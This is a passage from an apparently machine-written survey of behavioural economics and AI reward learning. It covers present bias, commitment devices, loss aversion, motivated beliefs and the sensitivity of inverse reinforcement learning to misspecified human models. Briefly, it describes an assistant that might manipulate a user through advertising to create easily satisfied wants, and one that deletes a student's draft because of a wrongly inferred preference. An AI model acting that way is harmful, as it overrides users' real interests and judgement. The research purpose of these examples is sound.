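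They suppose that people read the amounts correctly but judge the bet by a rough sense of how large each amount is. That sense works on ratios, so 5 and 10 feel as far apart as 50 and 100. In the model, the mind registers the logarithm of each amount plus noise of variance ν², and then shrinks it towards the amounts the person is used to, whose logarithms have variance σ². The shrinking narrows the gap between a large prize and a smaller sure payment. For a prize X with probability p to seem as good as a sure payment C, the ratio has to be

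X/C = (1/p)^(1 + ν²/σ²)

Suppose the noise variance is a tenth of σ², and she must choose between a sure 5 cents and an even chance of a prize. A fair prize would be 10 cents, but she will require 5 × 2^1.1 = 10.7 cents. Khaw and colleagues cite a subject in a 1951 experiment who was indifferent at about that prize. The premium is 7 per cent whether the stakes are cents or hundreds of dollars, so it doesn't imply absurd caution about large bets.

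To test this, they gave each of 20 Columbia University students several hundred choices between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58 per cent chance of a prize. As the model predicts, how often the students gambled depended almost entirely on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount, with some departure at $31.40. A person with a suitable taste for risk would also respond only to ratios, so this result alone can't show that the model is right. Khaw and colleagues put more weight on the finding that people whose choices are more random also tend to be more averse to risk, which a fixed taste for risk would not produce. Other researchers have found that mental distraction increases risk aversion.

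These bets offered a prize or nothing, so nobody in the experiment could lose money, whereas the homeowner who refuses to sell for less than he paid is trying to avoid a loss. None of these models explains motivated belief, because the effort of reading isn't what keeps the man from opening the letter from the clinic.

### What an assistant should do if this view is right

Suppose a user plans to take $35 today instead of $50 in a year. Her assistant tells her that waiting would earn her a 43 per cent return, and she decides to wait. If she had misjudged the return, the assistant has helped her make the choice she would have made had she been better at arithmetic, without changing what she wants or removing an option. Gabaix and Laibson hold that discounting of this kind need not be respected as a preference, and Enke and colleagues describe the anomalies they study as errors to reduce.

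The kind of help should depend on what the user finds difficult. If she can't combine amounts and dates, the assistant should do the calculation and put both options in the same terms. If she can't picture the outcome, a concrete description or an hour to think may help her more than a number. The description has to be fair, because in Gabaix and Laibson's model, better information reduces the noise in her estimate, while a description of only the benefits shifts the estimate itself, possibly past the true value. A penalty for changing her mind would be harmful, because it would stop her from acting on what she learns later.

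Such information has sometimes changed behaviour outside the laboratory. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Liebman and Luttmer, who taught older workers how much their Social Security payments would grow if they retired later. Labour supply rose by four percentage points in the following year. Gabaix and Laibson also acknowledge that many financial education programmes have had little effect.

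The case for explaining is weaker when the user has had plenty of chances to learn. If the gym user skips because she can't foresee what a session will do for her, each session should improve her forecast, and her attendance should rise over the months. If she still goes one evening in five after a year, either she has known about the benefits for some time or they arrive too slowly for her to notice, in which case the assistant could show them to her.

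## The view that these biases are motives or preferences

Enke and colleagues still found a small present bias after allowing for the difficulty of the calculation, although their experiments used money. People cannot save or borrow unpleasant work as they can money, so economists who think present bias is part of what people want have looked for it in choices about such work.

### Planning one thing and doing another

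Laibson (2018), in *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium*, illustrates the theory with a worker who chooses how much effort to make. An effort of e lowers her utility by e²/2 when she makes it and raises it by e in the next period. When she plans ahead, she maximises e − e²/2 and prefers e = 1. When the time comes, she discounts only the later benefit, so she maximises β·e − e²/2 and chooses e = β. If β is 0.6, she plans 1 unit of effort and makes 0.6. By her long-run standard, the planned effort is worth 0.5 and her actual effort is worth 0.42.

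Like the impatient gym user, she already knows the cost and the reward, so more information about either would not change what she does.

Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin added the case of the partly naive person, who knows she is impatient but underestimates how much. If this worker believes her β is 0.8, she wants to make an effort of 1, expects to make 0.8 and makes 0.6. For a patient person with accurate expectations, all three numbers would be the same.

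### Greek letters instead of dollars

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, recruited 102 Berkeley students for a seven-week experiment. The students transcribed rows of blurry Greek letters and completed lines in a version of Tetris. Each task took about fifty seconds. In week 1 they divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at five exchange rates, with each task done in week 2 replacing between 0.5 and 1.5 tasks in week 3. In week 2 they made the same decisions again, with the earlier share of the work now due that day. A random draw determined which decision counted. Everyone who finished received $100 in week 7, so the timing of the work did not affect their pay.

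The main analysis covers 80 students. On average they assigned 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they decided in advance and 24.1 when they decided on the day, which corresponds to a β of 0.89. When the same students divided cash between dates, their β was 0.97, and a student's present bias about work was unrelated to their present bias about money.

Poor foresight could also produce this reversal, if the students pictured next week's Greek letters less clearly than today's and so they seemed less tiresome. But the students had little to picture, because they did ten tasks of each kind before every decision and next week's tasks were of the same kind.

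They might still have been too optimistic about how much time they would have next week. The economist Matthew Gibson and his co-authors tested for this optimism by observing how people respond to information about their own past choices. They rejected the hypothesis that present bias alone causes such reversals, and suggested that giving people this information can reduce procrastination. So the reversals may come from both present bias and a correctable mistake.

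Other estimates of present bias about effort are often larger. *The Conceptual Foundations of Self-Control and its Link to Impulsivity and Attention* (Cobb-Clark, Silva-Goncalves and colleagues, 2026) cites recent reviews that put β between 0.64 and 0.86 for non-monetary outcomes, and between 0.91 and 0.97 for money. The usual design may even understate the bias by leaving the consequences of choices uncertain. In the Berkeley experiment, each decision made on the day had only a 9 per cent chance of counting. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was both certain and immediate.

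In a later experiment, Augenblick and Rabin asked students to choose how much to transcribe at various wages, for the same day and for later dates, and to predict their own future choices. The students worked less than they had predicted. Laibson describes a related online experiment by Anastassia Fedyk, in which the estimated β was 0.82. Participants believed that other people's β was 0.87, but their predictions about themselves implied a β of 1.03, which means no present bias. They evidently knew that people put off unpleasant work. A general explanation of procrastination would have told them little new, and they might well have applied it only to other people.

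### Why a wish to be bound matters

Poor foresight can also produce a β below 1, so finding one can't settle the dispute. But a person with poor foresight wants to leave Wednesday's decision until Wednesday, when she will know more. A person who knows she is present-biased may instead want a *commitment device*, an arrangement that restricts or penalises her own later choices.

In week 4, Augenblick and colleagues offered their students a commitment device that raised from 10 to 90 per cent the chance that an advance decision would count. When the device was free, 59 per cent of the students took it. These students generally had more reason to want it, because in the first weeks of the experiment they had moved an average of 3.6 tasks away from the current day, compared with 0.9 for the others. Poor foresight does not predict that students who postpone more work will be more likely to take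 the device.

But when the device cost 25 cents, 91 per cent of the students preferred to do without it. That may not show much, since 3.6 tasks take about three minutes and even a student who wanted the device might not think three minutes worth 25 cents. However, Laibson observes that participants in such experiments are rarely willing to pay for commitment. He can name only a few products that exist purely to restrict their buyers, such as web-blocking software and an alarm clock that jumps off the nightstand.

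Many institutions restrict the people who join them. Universities set quizzes and attendance rules, employers set deadlines and ask for progress reports, and mortgages make homeowners save. Yet these institutions seldom advertise their restrictions. Laibson calls this the *commitment puzzle*. If people knew how impatient they were, a university could attract students by promising weekly quizzes, but if they didn't know, exploiting their impatience would seem more profitable than restraining it.

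His solution is that people are largely naive but choose a university or employer by its reputation and how earlier members fared, without predicting their own behaviour there. Institutions whose rules make people work therefore succeed, even though nobody asked for those rules.

This solution fits the facts, but it weakens the test, because a naive person sees no need for a commitment device and a patient person with poor foresight doesn't want one either. So if the gym user declines to put down money she would lose by staying home, her assistant can't rule out that she is impatient.

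Even someone who knows she is biased can have good reason to decline a binding arrangement. Suppose a session still brings the gym user 8 units of health and takes 6 units of effort on an ordinary evening, but 14 when she is ill or exhausted. If she is free to choose, she stays at home on both kinds of evening. Under a strictly binding arrangement, she gains 2 units on each ordinary evening and loses 6 on each bad one, so the arrangement is worth having only if ordinary evenings are more than three times as common as bad ones.

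### Contracts to exercise less

Carrera and colleagues tested whether people who accept commitments want them for self-control. Gym members chose between an unconditional $80 and $80 paid only if they visited at least a set number of times in four weeks. When the target was 8 visits, 64 per cent of members chose the conditional payment, compared with 49 per cent when it was 12 and 32 per cent when it was 16. Such contracts can change behaviour. Members who were randomly given the 12-visit incentive made about 3.5 more visits.

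But Carrera and colleagues also offered $80 if the member went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, depending on the threshold, and about half of those who took a contract to go more also took one to go less. It is hard to see how both could be part of the same plan for self-control. They ruled out that members had confused the two kinds of contract, and suggest that people make errors in valuing complicated offers and that some feel pressure to say yes.

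Random errors can create a lot of apparent demand. If 5 per cent of people want a contract and everyone has a 10 per cent chance of choosing wrongly, 14 per cent will sign up (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1).

Signing up was also unrelated to how present-biased a member was. The drop in sign-ups among members who had become more aware of their bias makes sense if their evenings were unpredictable. A person who realises how often she will fail to go can see how likely she is to miss the target and lose the $80. Members who accepted the contracts lost the equivalent of $8 to $19 on average, depending on the target. Some missed the target, and others put off their visits and then crammed in too many at the end.

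Carrera and colleagues had a better way to find out whether members wanted to change their own behaviour. Suppose a member expects to make 8 visits, and someone offers her an extra dollar for each one. If she is content with her future choices, a small increase like this is worth about $8 to her, the extra money she expects to collect. If she would pay $10 for it, the other $2 must be the value she places on being pushed to go more often. In a large group, random errors in these valuations tend to cancel out, which they don't when the answer is only yes or no.

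On average, members valued an extra visit by their future selves at between $1.78 and $3.00, on top of any money they would earn. Information about their overestimates raised this value. These results support the motivational view more strongly than the number of contracts signed does, because someone who only perceives the future imprecisely has no reason to pay to change what she will do.

### The cost of resisting temptation

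Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer offer another reason to want fewer options. In their model, a tempting option is unpleasant to have available, even for a person who resists it. Each option x has a value u(x) by the person's long-run standard and an immediate pull v(x). A set of options A is then worth

U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y range over the options in A. The person chooses the option with the highest sum of value and pull. The cost of self-control is the difference between the strongest pull in the set and the pull of the option she chooses.

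Suppose going to the gym has a value of 2 and no pull, while staying at home has no long-run value and a pull of 1.5. The user goes to the gym, since 2 is more than 1.5, but the evening is worth only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 to her. If staying at home were impossible, the evening would be worth 2, so she would give up as much as 1.5 units to remove an option she would not choose anyway. If the pull of staying at home rose to 3, she would stay.

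Explaining the benefits makes no difference if she already knows u and v. A reward learner using only her attendance in the first case would detect no problem, since she goes every time. Present bias differs because a present-biased person wants to restrict herself only if she expects to lapse otherwise.

Cobb-Clark and colleagues compared the two theories in an experiment with 443 Australian adults over four weeks. Participants watched slowly changing numbers on a screen and, when prompted, typed the last one shown. At intervals they could take a break and watch funny videos, but each extra minute cost them about 8 cents on average. Before starting, they ranked three arrangements: a single break, every scheduled break, or a free choice each time.

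Two hundred participants preferred the single break to any other option and were willing to do extra minutes of work to get it. Of these, 138 expected to take the number of breaks they considered ideal even with a free choice. Present bias can't easily explain why they would do extra work to restrict themselves, but a cost of resisting temptation can. Some may also have wanted to avoid interruptions from offers. Later, 67 of the 138 took more breaks than they had called ideal, so many who expected to resist were overconfident.

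Cobb-Clark and colleagues measured present bias much as Augenblick and colleagues did, by letting participants divide extra work between two weeks and then decide again on the day. The correlation between present bias and demand for commitment was about −0.04, practically zero. This agrees with what Carrera and colleagues found at the gym and casts doubt on the link found among the 80 Berkeley students. Wanting commitment is therefore a poor guide to who is present-biased, but people's tendency to postpone unpleasant work when it falls due doesn't depend on that link.

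### Losses measured against expectations

Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin treat loss aversion as part of a person's preferences. In their model, she cares about an outcome c for its own sake and also about how it compares with a reference point r. If we count money dollar for dollar, the value of the outcome is

c + η·(c − r) when c is at least r

c + η·L·(c − r) when c is below r

Here η is the weight she puts on gains and losses, and L, which is above 1, measures how much more strongly she feels a loss than an equal gain. Kőszegi and Rabin take the reference point to be what the person recently expected. If she thought several outcomes were possible, she compares the result with each of them and weights each comparison by that outcome's probability.

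In the coin toss from earlier, she wins $110 or loses $100. Let η be 1 and L be 3. If someone offers her the bet unexpectedly, she was expecting no gain or loss, so refusing is worth 0. A win is worth 110 + 110 = 220 to her and a loss is worth −100 − 300 = −400, so accepting is worth −90 on average and she refuses.

Now suppose she has been expecting to take the bet. If she refuses, giving up a possible $110 feels like a loss, which counts triple, and escaping a possible $100 loss feels like a gain. Refusing is therefore worth 0.5 × (−330) + 0.5 × 100 = −115. If she accepts, she gains $5 on average, but she also compares her result with the one she might have had. A quarter of the time she wins and compares this with losing, which is a gain of 210. Another quarter of the time she loses and compares this with winning, which is a loss of 210 that counts as 630. Accepting is worth 5 + (210 −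 630)/4 = −100, which is better than −115, so she takes the bet.

She understands the odds perfectly in both cases, so a clearer explanation would not change her answer. Advance notice could change it if it led her to expect to take the bet. A learner that attributed loss aversion to information-processing costs might see her accept after a week's notice and wrongly conclude that she had needed the week to work out the odds.

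### Beliefs worth protecting

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole treat some beliefs as assets that people acquire, enjoy and defend. People may avoid, forget or explain away contrary evidence because it threatens the comfort or motivation these beliefs provide.

For the man with the unopened letter from the clinic, comfort can outweigh useful information. Suppose he thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that he is well, and he enjoys 10 units of comfort as long as he believes he is more likely well than ill. If he is ill, opening the letter lets him start treatment early, which is worth 8 units. Leaving it closed gives him 10 units, while opening it gives him an expected 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4, so he leaves it closed. If early treatment were worth 12 units, opening the letter would give him an expected 10.6, and he would open it.

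A model of information costs predicts that a man is more likely to read a letter about his health if it is shorter and clearer. But a clear letter is also harder to explain away, so if he suspects bad news he may prefer a vague one. If someone reads the letter to him and he accepts what it says, he loses the comfort of not knowing and has every reason to start treatment. So even on the view that his bias is a motive, he would act on the facts if he were fully informed, but he has a reason to avoid learning them.

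A belief that motivates is different, because losing it can make a person's choices worse. Bénabou and Tirole point out that confidence can help someone who would otherwise give in to present bias. Suppose the gym user, whose β is 0.6, believes each session brings her 11 units of health, when the true figure is 8. On the evening, going seems worth 0.6 × 11 − 6 = +0.6, and with the same passing moods as before she goes 65 per cent of the time. If her assistant convinced her of the true figure, her attendance would fall to 23 per cent, although each session would still be worth a net 2 units by her own long-run standard.

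## The view that choices alone cannot show the mechanism

Gabaix and Laibson can explain a person's delays by poor foresight, and O'Donoghue and Rabin can explain the same delays by impatience. Other economists and computer scientists assume neither explanation in advance. Both often fit the same record of choices, so a learner that assumes one from the start may have no way to discover that its assumption is wrong.

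### Frictions and mental gaps

Economists encountered this problem when they studied consumers who lose money by ignoring information they could easily use. *Frictions or Mental Gaps* (Handel and Schwartzstein, 2018) divides the causes into two groups. *Frictions* include search costs, switching costs and rational inattention. *Mental gaps* are faults in how a person sees the problem, such as a wrong belief about how things work or a failure to think of an important feature of the choice.

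Suppose 1,000 employees each lose $300 a year because they are in the wrong health plan. Their employer could offer a free tool that compares the plans in a minute, or could enrol everyone in the better plan unless they object. The tool helps employees who face a friction, in this case that they found the comparison too tiresome. It doesn't help employees with a mental gap, who are sure that the more expensive plan must be better and so never open the tool. If 800 employees face the friction and 200 have the mental gap, the tool saves $240,000 a year. If those numbers are reversed, it saves $60,000. Automatic enrolment saves $300,000 in both cases, as long as nobody opts out. The enrolment records are the same in both cases, so the employer can't use them to work out how much the tool would save.

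Handel and Schwartzstein call the tool a *mechanism policy*, one that reduces a particular friction or mental gap without otherwise steering people. Automatic enrolment is an *allocation policy*, which steers people strongly towards better options. Predicting the effect of a mechanism policy requires knowing why people choose badly, whereas for an allocation policy it can be enough to know how much they would gain from the better option. Handel and Schwartzstein found that most of the highly cited papers in this field either assume a single mechanism or lump several together.

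An assistant's explanation is also a mechanism policy, so its effect depends on the cause of the behaviour. Motivational biases add to the possible causes. An impatient employee may know which plan is better and intend to fill in the form next week. In the records she looks like someone with a high switching cost, but she would learn nothing new from the comparison tool.

### Several explanations for one delay

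The same problem arose in reward learning in the 2010s. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice put off a tedious task until the last of nine days. A learning model that allowed only for random noise in her choices came to assign a high probability to her not caring about the task.

The learner's confidence followed from how Steinhardt and Evans set up the task. Doing the work lowers Alice's utility by 1 unit whichever day she does it, and the reward for finishing shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A patient person who cares enough about the task will do it on the first day, and one who doesn't care enough will never do it. So each day of waiting counts as evidence that Alice doesn't care enough. When she finally does the work, her behaviour fits neither kind of patient person, so the learner attributes it to noise.

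Present bias explains the sequence. Suppose finishing is worth 2 units to Alice, her β is 0.6 and she is naive about it. On any day, working at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 1 = 0.2 to her. Working tomorrow seems to be worth 0.6 × (2 − 1) = 0.6, minus a tiny amount for the delay. She therefore puts the work off until the ninth day, when she can't delay any longer and chooses 0.2 over 0.

But Alice may also have been waiting to hear whether anyone still needed the work, and the answer may have come on day nine. If so, she would have finished the task eight days earlier if an assistant had found out on day one and told her. If she is present-biased and already knows that the work is needed, the same message would change nothing. Even the version of Steinhardt and Evans's learner that includes hyperbolic discounting would miss the waiting explanation, because it doesn't account for missing information.

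Evans and colleagues built a learner that allows for both false beliefs and time inconsistency. In their example, a walker who takes the long route to a vegetarian café may be avoiding a donut shop. But if the longer route also passes a noodle shop that has closed, she may have set out for noodles and settled for the café when she found the noodle shop closed. Telling her about the closure beforehand would change her route only if she had wanted noodles.

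The learner can't tell from the route which explanation is right, but it can infer what else each one requires. The noodle explanation is likely only if she expected the shop to be open and liked noodles a lot. The temptation explanation requires that she liked the café enough to walk further for it, but not so much that she could walk past the donuts without giving in.

Evans and colleagues also asked people to explain such walks. When 71 people saw one of two walks without learning what the walker knew, they mostly explained it by false beliefs or simple preferences, and less often by time inconsistency. The learner also ranked time inconsistency lower, because temptation produces these routes only if the walker's preferences fall within a narrow range. In another experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the neighbourhood and had chosen the café twice before. They rated temptation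 as the most plausible explanation. The routes were similar in both experiments, so the explanations probably changed because of what people had learned about the walker.

The agreement between the learner and the human judges is encouraging, but it doesn't show that either was right, because the walkers were figures on a grid with no real motives to check against. People also disagreed with one another. After seeing three walks, two of which ended at the donut shop, 54 per cent of 50 people thought the walker preferred the café.

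### When a complete record is not enough

More observations might reveal which of these explanations is true of Alice. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a learner could infer about a person if it already knew her entire *policy*, meaning what she would do in every possible situation. Alice's policy would include what she would do after any message, reminder or change of deadline.

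Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's policy as the product of a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all of the person's errors and biases. They prove that for any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed policy, because a planner can output what the person does regardless of the reward function.

With such a planner, we can say that Alice wants nothing and acts for no reason. We could also give a reward of 1 to every action she takes and 0 to every other action, and say that she always takes the most rewarding action and so never makes a mistake. If we reverse the signs and say that she always takes the least rewarding action, everything she does is a mistake. These three accounts predict the same behaviour everywhere.

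Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations does not rule out the three absurd accounts. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A few extra lines of code can turn any correct account of Alice into her policy, so no correct account can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three absurd accounts add only a few lines to the policy, so they are close to the minimum complexity.

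A believable account is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For example, an irrelevant number can affect how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support their conjecture about length with informal arguments, but they prove that any believable account is about as simple as its mirror image, in which the person wants the opposite and pursues it in the opposite way. Both results assume a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly.

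The difficulty also arises between two sensible accounts, one in which Alice's extra weight on the present is an error in her planner and one in which it is part of what she values. If her manager moves the deadline to the first day, both accounts predict that she will do the work that day. If her impatience is an error, the new deadline benefits her slightly, because she finishes early. If it is part of what she values, the deadline makes her do unpleasant work on a day when she would rather have relaxed. We can't determine which account is true from her behaviour, however much of it we observe.

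Steinhardt and Evans make the same point with a smoker called Bob, who would keep smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about the health effects, or think he would start smoking again anyway. A learner that believes Bob values smoking will predict his behaviour correctly in many circumstances, including when someone offers him the treatment. Steinhardt and Evans still think an assistant should not offer him cigarettes at random moments, because he may not value smoking.

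We can therefore know how an explanation would change someone's behaviour without knowing whether the change would be good for her. Allocation policies have a similar limit. An employer who enrols people automatically needs to know which plan is better for them, even if it doesn't need to know why they chose badly. That is fairly easy when one plan costs $300 less for the same cover, and much harder when the choice is between smoking and quitting.

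In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann apply their result to advertising. Suppose someone buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement. She may really want the product whenever she has seen the advertisement, or the advertisement may have overridden her judgement. Both accounts fit all of her behaviour, but an assistant that gives the first even a small probability may have a reason to manipulate her. It could push her towards wants that are very easy to satisfy, and the gain from satisfying them might be large enough to make up for the small chance that they are genuine.

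To rule out the bad accounts, a learner needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People seem to share such assumptions already, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of them would let a learner infer the rest from data.

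Evidence about how a person reached a decision might also help. A poker player with a strong hand, for example, might call because she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she might call because she wants to charm her opponent by losing to him and has concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. If we could see which calculation she made, we could tell the two motives apart, but we would first have to know what each step in her thinking meant.

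### How much harm a wrong model does

Most reward-learning methods avoid this problem by choosing a behavioural model in advance. No such model is perfect, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward becomes less accurate as errors in the model grow.

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied this with simulated people whose true rewards they could set. They started from the equation a rational agent uses to value its situation and changed one part at a time to create people with biases such as shortsightedness, optimism and loss aversion. In one set of tests, the learner had to find the true reward function among 64 candidates.

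Treating a biased person as rational apart from noise could be worse than ignoring her behaviour. If a learner starts with equal probability on all 64 candidates, the true one has a probability of 1/64, and with the wrong model each observation can lower it further. But a learner that assumed the right type of bias and only roughly the right strength did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This suggests that, for an assistant, identifying the mechanism matters more than measuring its strength precisely.

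With a correct model, a biased person could even be easier to learn from than a rational one. Chan and colleagues describe a driver who plans well ahead and merges the same way whether or not she likes speed. A shortsighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake instead, which reveals her preference. Every bias they simulated, except the one representing loss aversion, made people more informative at some strength.

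Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one pessimistic theorem and one optimistic one. The pessimistic theorem covers continuous actions, such as steering. However close the assumed model is to the person's true behaviour, there could be a person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value. Hong and colleagues constructed this person by changing the probabilities of exactly the actions in the data, and they consider such a precise mismatch unlikely in practice.

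The optimistic theorem puts a limit on the error:

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)

Here θ* denotes the parameters of the true reward, and θ̃ denotes the learner's estimate of them. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the assumed model predicts the person's actions when given the true reward. The average on the right is over the situations the person actually encounters. Halving the model's error also halves the upper bound on the error in the reward.

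Two conditions must hold. Exactly one reward function must fit the data best, and both the true and the assumed behaviour must be *strongly log-concave*. That is, the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, must curve downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter has started to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition. In their experiments with grid worlds and a spacecraft-landing game, small errors in the model did not lead to large errors in the reward, either for simulated biases or for a bias derived from real human play.

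Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much less hopeful conclusion. They object that many reward functions usually fit the data equally well, and that nobody has shown that strong log-concavity normally holds. They also object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of reward values. Multiplying all rewards by ten can produce a large distance without changing which behaviour is best, while two sets of very small rewards can be close together and favour opposite behaviour. Skalse and Abate instead compare how the two reward functions rank all possible policies, and find that by this measure very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

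A small example shows how both conclusions can be true. Suppose a task takes 10 units of effort now and brings 10.2 units later, so it is worth 0.2 overall. Under the Boltzmann rule with α = 1, a patient person does it 55 per cent of the time. A person with a β of 0.97 values it at 0.97 × 10.2 − 10 = −0.1 and does it 47 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes she is patient will infer that the task is worth −0.1 to her. This estimate is 0.3 units from the true value, a small error by Hong and colleagues' measure. But it wrongly ranks doing the task below not doing it, which is the largest possible error by Skalse and Abate's measure.

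The person loses at most 0.2 units from the mistake on this one task, so the second measure exaggerates the harm. The harm would be greater if an assistant used the same reversed ranking when much more was at stake. Skalse and Abate require a model to work for every reward function under consideration. Their result therefore shows that large errors are possible, but not how often real people would cause them.

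Skalse and Abate (2023) prove in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a wrong model is harmless only if the person behaves exactly as the model would predict for some reward function equivalent to her true one. Present bias can violate this condition even in a choice between two options. An impatient person who usually skips a worthwhile task behaves like a patient person who thinks the task isn't worthwhile, but the two rank doing the task and skipping it in opposite order.

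The optimistic theorem offers little protection against a wrong mechanism either. In the gym example, a Boltzmann learner given the true value of a session would predict that the user goes 88 per cent of the time, when she actually goes 23 per cent of the time. With a model error that large, the theorem allows a large error in the inferred reward. The learner that assumed rational inattention matched her attendance exactly and had the right reward, so it had no error by the theorem's measure. But that measure covers only situations she has already encountered, which don't include an evening after a clearer explanation. Both groups of researchers set out to limit the error in the inferred reward, which doesn't show how wrong an assistant's prediction about the effect of an explanation could be.

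### Learning the bias from data

Assuming the wrong bias is risky, so a learner might try to discover the bias instead. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* illustrates the risk with a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. A learner that assumes he discounts hyperbolically might conclude that he enjoys writing late into the night. An assistant acting on this conclusion might delete his draft so that he could enjoy writing it again.

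The experiments used simulated people who moved around a grid, and a neural network that could learn how they planned. Because of Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the network needed further assumptions. The experiments tested two approaches, both of which assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. The first gave the network the person's true rewards on some tasks. The network used those tasks to learn how she planned, and then inferred her rewards on the others. The second gave the network none of the rewards and assumed that her planning was close to optimal.

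Better networks would reduce the inaccuracy that outweighed the gain from learning the bias, but both approaches would still need assumptions that are hard to apply to present bias. One approach assumes that the designer knows a person's true rewards on some tasks, which requires having already decided whether impatience is an error. The other assumes that people plan almost optimally, which will be wrong wherever a bias is strong.

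The paper recommends combining learning from data with what psychologists already know about biases. The method that Banerjee and colleagues tested on simulated drivers partly does this, but its designers had to specify in advance that the errors came from limited attention.

A designer could also include several mechanisms and let the learner weigh them. Suppose an assistant thinks Alice is equally likely to be waiting for news or present-biased. On the first day, it tells her that the work is still needed. If she had been waiting for news, there is a 90 per cent chance that she will start that day. If she is present-biased, the chance is 10 per cent. When she doesn't start, the probability that she was waiting for news falls from 50 to 10 per cent. A learner that had considered only missing information would have to conclude that she hadn't taken the message in, and might send it again.

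## What a randomized information treatment can and cannot show

When the assistant tells Alice on the first day that her work is still needed, it can't observe what she would have done without the message. With many users like her, it could choose at random who gets the message and compare them with the rest. Economists call this an *information treatment*. It could be used to test the gym learner's prediction that an explanation will raise attendance from 23 to 96 per cent, but either a rise in attendance or the lack of one can have several causes.

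### Four groups of gym members

In *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2023) survey how economists have used information treatments to study subjects from tax to vaccination, and recommend how to design new experiments. At the gym, the experimenters would begin by asking each member how much good she thinks a session does her. Haaland and colleagues point out that numerical answers are easier to compare, because a phrase such as "very high" means different things to different people. They also suggest asking how sure she is, to distinguish a member who is confident but wrong from one who doesn't know.

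The answers are useful even before anyone gets an explanation, because the learner models the user as unsure of the benefits, while the true user is sure of them.

Next, the experimenters pick half of the members at random and give them the explanation. They ask these members what it said, to check that they understood it. They then ask everyone again how much good a session does, and record who goes.

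Asking the same question twice may reveal what the experimenters hope to find, and some people will repeat their first answer to be consistent. Haaland and colleagues suggest asking in a different way the second time, though they cite two studies in which asking about beliefs beforehand made little difference to the results. Paying people for accurate answers can make them more honest, especially about politics, but it may encourage them to look up the answer. Members who looked up the benefits of exercise would no longer be a good comparison for those who got the explanation.

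To test for present bias as well, the experimenters randomize when each member decides. Half decide on the evening itself, and half make a non-cancellable booking the day before. Combining this with the explanation creates four groups. The table shows how often four types of user would go.

| Type of user | Tonight, no explanation | Tonight, explanation | Day ahead, no explanation | Day ahead, explanation |
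|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient, knows the facts | 23% | 23% | 77% | 77% |
| Patient, doubts the benefits | 23% | 96% | 23% | 96% |
| Patient, pictures the future dimly | 23% | 88% | 77% | 88% |
| Impatient, thinks a session brings only 5 units of health | 5% | 23% | 35% | 77% |

The user who doubts the benefits is the inattentive user in the learner's model. The user who imagines the future only vaguely comes from Gabaix and Laibson's model. The figures for her assume that the explanation makes both the effort and the benefit perfectly clear to her.

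The experimenters need both changes. With only the explanation, they would have trouble telling the two patient users apart. With only the early booking, they couldn't tell the impatient user who knows the facts from the patient one who pictures the future only vaguely. The user who is both impatient and misinformed responds to both changes, and the explanation helps her by 42 points when she decides a day ahead, compared with 18 when she doesn't.

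### From an average to a share

Real gyms have a mixture of members. Suppose that 23 per cent of the members who decide tonight go without an explanation, and 34 per cent go with one. If every member is either impatient and well informed or patient and inattentive, only the inattentive ones respond, and each of them becomes 73 points more likely to go. If s is their share of the membership, then

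0.34 = 0.23 + 0.73·s, so s = 0.11/0.73 = 0.15

About 15 per cent of the members are inattentive, and the other 85 per cent would gain nothing from an explanation.

This estimate assumes that the gym has only these two types of member, that the explanation does nothing for the impatient ones, and that it cuts λ from 2 to 0.5 for every inattentive one. If the explanation only halved λ, an inattentive member would go 72 per cent of the time, and the same 11-point rise would imply that about 22 per cent of members are inattentive. The other pairs of q and λ that fit the attendance record imply shares of 14 to 19 per cent if the explanation again cuts λ to a quarter of its value. Even under the original assumptions, with 1,000 members in each group, each observed for one evening, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the rise runs from about 7 to 15 points, which puts the share between 10 and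 20 per cent.

The average can't even show that there are two types. Suppose instead that every member is patient but pictures the future dimly, and that the explanation makes 8 units of health look like 5.3 units instead of 4.8. Going would then seem worth about −0.7 instead of −1.2, and each member would go 34 per cent of the time.

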